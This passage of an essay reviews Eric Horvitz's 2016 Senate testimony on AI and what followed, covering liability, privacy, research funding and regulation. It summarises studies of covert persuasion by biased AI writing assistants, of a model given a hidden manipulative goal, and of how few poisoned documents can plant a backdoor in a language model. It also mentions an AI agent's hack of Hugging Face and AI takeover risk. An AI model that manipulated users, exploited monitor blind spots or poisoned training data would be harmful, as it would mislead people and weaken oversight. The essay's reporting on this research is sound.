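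The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group in Washington, sent the subcommittee a letter for the hearing. The group was then campaigning for "algorithmic transparency", the principle that people should be able to find out how a computer reached a decision about them. That principle focuses on the people affected by a decision, while Horvitz, in CRA's account, was concerned with the user. In the bail example, the user is the judge, but the defendant has the most to lose if the judge trusts a bad score.

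The Computing Community Consortium's *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024) made the defendant's case much more forcefully than Horvitz had. It called an opaque system "an accuser the defendant cannot face", and said the problem was clearest in pretrial detention, where courts jail people they have not yet convicted. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Can courts safeguard fairness in an AI age*, the group later published a follow-up article in a computing journal, and one researcher argued that AI belongs in criminal justice only if it makes the present system both fairer and more transparent. That test is demanding, though human judges can also be opaque.

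Horvitz told the senators that nobody had worked out who should pay or answer for an AI system's mistakes: "Who is responsible for what? Things are unsettled in this space." In the Tempe case, for example, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver, whose job was to catch the software's errors, had certainly been careless, but was also the only person to face criminal punishment.

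### Manipulation that people do not notice

Horvitz gave manipulation only three sentences. He thought developers could use machine learning and planning to build systems that influence people's beliefs and behaviour, perhaps without their noticing. He offered no evidence, but a good experiment has since tested almost exactly this claim.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues studied 2,582 people as they wrote about public issues. Some had an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to favour one side when it offered to complete their sentences. Dolan (2026) describes the two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in schools. Those with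 the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of its suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

The second experiment was stricter, because the researchers had measured its 1,097 participants' opinions weeks earlier. On topics including the death penalty and fracking, people who used the assistant again shifted towards its position, while the control group's opinions did not change. Telling people about the bias, either beforehand or afterwards, did not help. About three-quarters of those who had the assistant thought its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

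The researchers measured only short-term effects, so the shift may fade. Mor Naaman, one of them, told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election, but moving someone half a point on a survey about school tests is much less than changing their vote. Warnings may also work better when people can see that a machine is arguing with them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings in open conversations with a chatbot, where they did offer some protection.

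Horvitz wanted researchers to learn to detect and monitor manipulation, which looks difficult. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. They gave the company's Gemini 3 Pro model a hidden goal and counted how often it used manipulative tactics, such as exploiting a person's biases. How often the model used these tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A monitor that only counts such tactics could therefore miss conversations in which the model influenced people.

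### Privacy and corrupted training data

Horvitz's main privacy concern was that a model can infer something sensitive from data that look harmless. One protection he listed was adding random noise to data. In a simple version, each patient privately tosses a coin before answering a yes-or-no question, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and otherwise tosses again to pick a random answer. A single "yes" reveals little about a patient, but if 35 percent say yes, a researcher can calculate that the true share is about 20 percent. The noise makes results less precise, particularly for small groups. He also mentioned encryption, sharing only summary statistics, and letting people choose how much data to share in exchange for a more personal service.

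His last warning was about "machine learning attacks", in which someone slips false or biased examples into the data a system learns from. In 2022 Lohn told senators that there had still been "only a few attacks directly on AI systems", but the attack Horvitz described has turned out to need surprisingly few bad examples.

Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of a model's training data, so poisoning a larger dataset would take more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The largest dataset was more than forty times the size of the smallest. They added documents designed to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger.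 The number of documents needed stayed nearly the same across model and dataset sizes. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of such attacks, puts the number as low as 250.

This is probably because the trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so the model learns nothing different about it from the clean documents, however many there are. By the same reasoning, biasing a model's views on a familiar subject, which is closer to what Horvitz described, would probably take far more material. The study's main backdoor was also fairly harmless, since it only made the models produce gibberish, and today's leading models are much larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained.

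An attacker must also get the documents into the training data, past the filters that developers apply to web text. Earlier research mostly studied sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in one modern training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) instead studies text that an attacker plants across many ordinary web pages. It follows the text through web crawling and filtering to the finished model, and concludes that this kind of poisoning is possible.

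## What Horvitz and the other witnesses asked of government, and where they differed

Horvitz closed his written statement with six recommendations. Most would cost the government money, and few would limit what a company could do. That fits his usual response to the risks he had described, which was to have people study them. Brockman asked for many of the same things, as did Moore (2016) in *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*:

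| Horvitz's request | Brockman | Moore |
|---|---|---|
| Public money for AI research | The same, especially for basic research | The same, with long grants for leading professors |
| Research joining AI with law, policy, psychology, economics and ethics | Grants for experts in fields such as law and philosophy to work with AI researchers | Support for joint work by computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers |
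| Easy access to government data, subject to privacy and security | Public datasets, which he raised at the hearing | A shared network of data and knowledge that machines can read |
| Guidelines that government, industry and civil society write together | Closer coordination between industry and government | New forms of regulation |
| Privacy protection that does not limit innovation | Government help in leading the discussion of privacy, which he raised at the hearing | Research on privacy |
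| Training for technical jobs, and retraining for workers | More AI academics | More AI experts, and new kinds of worker training |

Horvitz didn't name a sum, agency or bill, so it is hard to say what would have satisfied his requests. He was especially cautious about standards. He wrote that "it may make sense" to set formal industry standards as experience with AI grew, provided that they "do not impede innovation". That condition, read strictly, rules out almost any standard, because even a sensible safety test delays a product. He probably meant that a standard's benefits should outweigh its drawbacks, but he didn't suggest who would judge that.

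He attached a similar condition to privacy, with better reason, because techniques such as adding noise to data make privacy and research conflict less than they seem to.

Microsoft stood to gain from public data and a larger supply of skilled workers, although universities and its competitors would have gained too. The list omits binding rules, which might have burdened the company. The request for research on AI's social consequences looks the least self-interested, because it could easily produce findings Microsoft would dislike.

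### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI two months before the hearing. Horvitz mentioned it only when introducing himself, though it was an obvious place to write the shared guidelines he wanted. Brockman cited it as evidence that the field was starting to organise itself.

The Partnership has since admitted universities and charities. In 2019 it published ten requirements for the risk scores that courts use in bail decisions, and found that existing tools largely failed to meet them. The next year it launched a public database of incidents in which AI systems had caused harm, similar to the reporting practice Horvitz had suggested. In 2023 it issued guidance on AI-generated media and on releasing large models.

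None of this is binding. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in 2020, saying it had not seen membership change how the companies behaved. That is a serious objection, because the Partnership was meant to improve their conduct. In slides from 2022, Horvitz listed the Partnership under "corporate self-regulation", and listed standards bodies, legislation and international treaties as other approaches. His testimony had left out legislation and treaties.

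### The cases the other witnesses made

Brockman's best argument for publicly funding research that rich companies already do was that they will tend to spend too little on it. Anyone can use a published discovery, so the company that paid for it captures only part of its value. He cited Jason Furman, then President Obama's chief economic adviser, for evidence that ideal spending on basic research was two to four times the actual level. The government's unclassified spending on AI was about $1.1 billion in 2015. Engadget reported that at the hearing Brockman compared roughly that sum with $8 billion from industry.

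He also wanted the research to stay open. He argued that companies could publish without losing their advantage, because whoever invents a technique is usually the first to deploy it. DeepMind, for example, had published its methods for playing Atari games but had not disclosed how it used them in Google's data centres.

This part of Brockman's case has not held up well. He told the senators that losing openness was "the biggest risk" and wrote that industry laboratories were "publishing everything they discover". The Register pointed out at the time that Apple had published no papers and that no paper explained how IBM's Watson worked. In 2023 OpenAI itself released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size or training data, citing competition and safety.

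His case for public contests was stronger. Contests give researchers a common target and show outsiders results that are hard to exaggerate. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless cars over a 150-mile desert course, and the best entrant covered seven miles. Three years later, six of eleven teams completed a course with city-style traffic.

Moore was most worried about the supply of AI experts. He estimated that one computer science graduate with expert AI training added $5 million to $10 million to a company's profits. Companies could therefore outbid universities for the professors who train the next experts. Each company gains from hiring a professor, but if enough do, everyone runs short of new experts. Moore suggested multi-year "star grants" for the top 100 researchers, more graduate fellowships, and continued efforts to attract talent from abroad.

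He also called for a science of "safety, dependability, and trust". He warned that traditional verification did not fully suit systems that keep learning, so researchers would need new methods and places to test them. Horvitz had recommended verification without that reservation.

Chien made the simplest case for public funding. "We need AI to explore the nooks and crannies of the Solar System," he said, but there was "no clear financial motive" to build it. He described a satellite that AI had been running for about a dozen years, and Mars rovers that use AI to navigate. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and longer to reach the moons of Jupiter, so operators on Earth cannot steer a rover around obstacles in real time.

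Brockman could argue only that companies would do too little basic research, whereas they might do none of Chien's kind of research. NASA can borrow methods from industry, but someone still has to adapt them to spacecraft. AIAA's *Exploring Other Worlds Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Chien made much the same case nine years later about the search for life on other worlds.

### Where they disagreed

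All four wanted more research money, and each had a first priority close to his own work. Those priorities matter when the budget is limited. If Moore was right about the shortage of experts, new grants would partly raise the salaries of the existing ones. But training new experts is slow. A twelve-year-old who took up computing after the hearing would be 22 now, so the funding Brockman asked for would have had an effect sooner.

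On regulation, Horvitz relied most on voluntary cooperation. Moore thought the lack of regulation was an obstacle, and that American inventions would "take root abroad" without progress on it. A company can't confidently sell a driverless car until someone has decided where it may drive. Moore wanted regulatory experiments, government purchases of AI products, and a role for the states as "laboratories of democracy". The purpose was to get products into use, so he was not really asking for stricter regulation than Horvitz was.

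Brockman cared most about measurement. He wanted the government to monitor the whole field and forecast its progress, including when important applications would arrive. Horvitz wanted to monitor AI's effects on society, particularly on jobs. Those effects appear only after people start using a system, whereas a test of its abilities can give some warning. The government eventually adopted a version of Brockman's idea, setting up an institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) after 2023 to test advanced models.

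### When Skynet goes online

Cruz raised general AI by asking the witnesses, "In a nod to Terminator, does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" He also asked whether Elon Musk was right that building AI was like "summoning the demon". According to CRA, the panel agreed that there was no imminent threat but that people should start thinking about the dangers.

According to Route Fifty's paraphrase, Horvitz replied that nothing like Skynet was remotely possible with current technology. He thought it was worth starting early on basic questions, such as how to stop systems from changing their own programming. In 2015 he had been more dismissive. ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* quotes him on the prospect of losing control of AI: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." His answer to Cruz was better because it gave a reason to prepare even if his optimism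 was wrong.

Moore called existing systems "idiot savants" that could only search the space people prescribed for them, though his written statement raised the possibility that deep learning would lead to general AI. Brockman said general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away".

The lower end of that range looks about right, though a range that wide is hard to get wrong. Brockman expected general AI to handle many tasks and to improvise when it ran into trouble. The leading models of late 2026, which write software, prove theorems and interpret images, fit that description fairly well. "Idiot savants" was a reasonable description of AI in 2016 but no longer is. Researchers still disagree about whether AI will soon match people at everything.

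They also disagree about the danger. Skynet is "not at hand", according to a July article in Fortune (2026) that also covered an OpenAI agent's hack of the AI company Hugging Face. In the Terminator films, Skynet is self-aware and runs the military, but an AI agent can do serious damage without self-awareness or military control.

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said in 2025 that even AI's creators put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 30 percent, and that no other technology would be allowed such a risk. In March 2025, Cruz asked Musk his Skynet question, and Musk answered 10 to 20 percent, according to Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on 'The View'*. These numbers are personal judgements, and nobody has a good method for calculating them.

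Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that human-level AI could be decades away. If he is right, researchers have more time to solve the problem of control. Sceptics also argue that people can always switch off a data centre, but that helps only if somebody notices the trouble soon enough.

Horvitz's example of systems that change their own programming no longer sounds remote. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, telling a hearing that AI systems would soon conduct their own research and development. Horvitz's own warnings have become more urgent. In June 2026, he and the computer scientist Robert West warned of a "narrowing window" for understanding AI, according to *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap* (Udinmwen, 2026).

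### What happened to research money, data and privacy

Horvitz, Moore and Chien later served together on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Horvitz's testimony had given no spending figure, but the commission's final report, in 2021, recommended doubling non-defence spending on AI research every year to reach $32 billion by 2026. Actual spending has stayed far below that.

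Researchers later got some of the access Horvitz wanted. A 2019 law required federal agencies to publish their data in machine-readable form by default. In 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which offers researchers computing power and data. In *Opening Statement of Subcommittee Chairman Brandon Williams*, Williams traced it to the National AI Initiative law of 2020 and said the Energy Department would contribute its Summit supercomputer.

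The Trump administration then cut research grants. Stimson Center's *Reverse Sputnik* counts 1,300 NSF grants that the administration ended or froze in its first year, leaving about $700 million unspent. *$1 billion in cuts*, a report on Horvitz's January 2026 interview with the *Financial Times*, counts more than 1,600, worth nearly $1 billion. Either sum is roughly a tenth of the NSF's annual budget, which the administration also tried to cut by more than half.

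Horvitz told the newspaper that he found it "hard to see the logic" of competing with other nations while making these cuts. Without federal support, he said, the country would be "decades away" from where it is now in AI. He had already argued for such funding in *Keeping the Dream Alive*, an article he co-wrote for a computing journal. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, for example, used public grants to develop reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. The leading AI companies now use it to train their models.

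The administration's defenders say that money is a poor measure of science. Babin told the House science committee in July 2026 that "funding alone is not a measurement of success" (*Opening Statement of Chairman Babin*). The White House has also promised $5 billion for AI in science (Scientific American, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026), but that money will come from the budgets of agencies such as the NSF and NASA, while total science funding is due to fall in 2027. Using AI to speed up research also has a different aim from funding the open-ended work that produced AI.

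Congress considered broad privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 but passed neither, while California and then about twenty other states wrote their own laws. The federal government did more with the techniques Horvitz recommended. The Census Bureau added mathematical noise to its 2020 results to protect individuals, though some researchers and state officials complained that this made figures for small places less reliable.

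### Standards, state laws and the 2025 hearing

In January 2023 NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which is about as close as the government has come to meeting Horvitz's fourth request. By then Microsoft wanted more. Kahn (2023) reported in *Microsoft: Advanced A.I. models need government regulation* that the company was calling for a new agency, with rules similar to the anti-fraud safeguards that banks follow. That September, Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) asked senators for rules covering both those who build AI systems and those who use them.

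On 8 May 2025 Cruz, by then chairman of the full Commerce Committee, held another AI hearing in the same room as the first. Peters attended again. The witnesses included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. They urged a hands-off approach, according to *Transcript: Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025). This was a big change for Altman, who had asked the Senate for a licensing agency two years earlier.

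Cruz had also changed his emphasis. In 2016 he had listened politely to requests for guidelines and best practices. *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the Senate Commerce Committee's printed record, records him describing government "guidance documents" as "seemingly something out of Orwell" and mocking the idea that engineers need bureaucrats to teach them best practices. He wanted the government to take a light touch, as it had with the internet in the 1990s, and noted that the American economy, once about the same size as Europe's, was now more than 50 percent larger. This comparison is weak evidence about regulation, since Cruz himself credited shale gas and oil with much of the difference, and exchange rates also affect it.

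Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, replied that the committee had approved seven bills the year before, including two on NIST standards, and suggested that Cruz had helped stall them. Cruz promised a bill for a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies could test AI products under relaxed rules. Moore had proposed something similar in 2016.

The states, Moore's "laboratories of democracy," fared worse. That month House Republicans added a clause to their tax bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI*.

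In June, Horvitz told a meeting of AI researchers to be wary of "bumper stickers" claiming that regulation slows progress, and said "It can speed us up done properly." The Guardian's *Regulation 'done properly' can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist* first reported him as saying that the ban on state laws would "hold us back". The newspaper corrected this three days later. He had used those words to describe what opponents of regulation say, and his quoted remarks took no position on the ban. They were still more favorable to regulation than his testimony, which had treated standards mainly as a possible obstacle to innovation.

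Microsoft told the newspaper that it supported a single federal law on the safety of the most advanced models, with states keeping their traditional powers in other areas. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban. Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, warned that opposition to the ban was weaker than the vote suggested, because many senators objected to how it had been drafted. Cruz promised to bring the ban back, and in December Trump announced an executive order against state AI laws.

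Supporters of a federal moratorium on state AI regulation say that companies can't easily comply with fifty sets of rules. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) attributes the campaign to "conservative ideology, cash, and China". The complaint about fifty sets of rules is fair, but it is a better argument for replacing state laws with a federal one than for having none. In January 2026, *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte* was still telling Congress to enact a federal framework.

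Horvitz returned to the question of responsibility at Stanford in February 2026. The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026) reports his prediction that AI companies would "become like electric power companies", which can't guarantee the safety of everything their customers plug in. He said hospitals should test medical models on their own patients, because a model that works in one hospital can fail in another. That is good advice, but the comparison also conveniently moves responsibility away from companies like his own, even though governments regulate power companies closely.

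That June the Commerce Department, citing a cybersecurity risk, used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models. A new executive order had created a review of models before release, but it was voluntary. Smith said Anthropic had refused a request to take its Fable model off the market. He defended the government's decision to act but complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*). He said export control was the only regulatory tool officials had.
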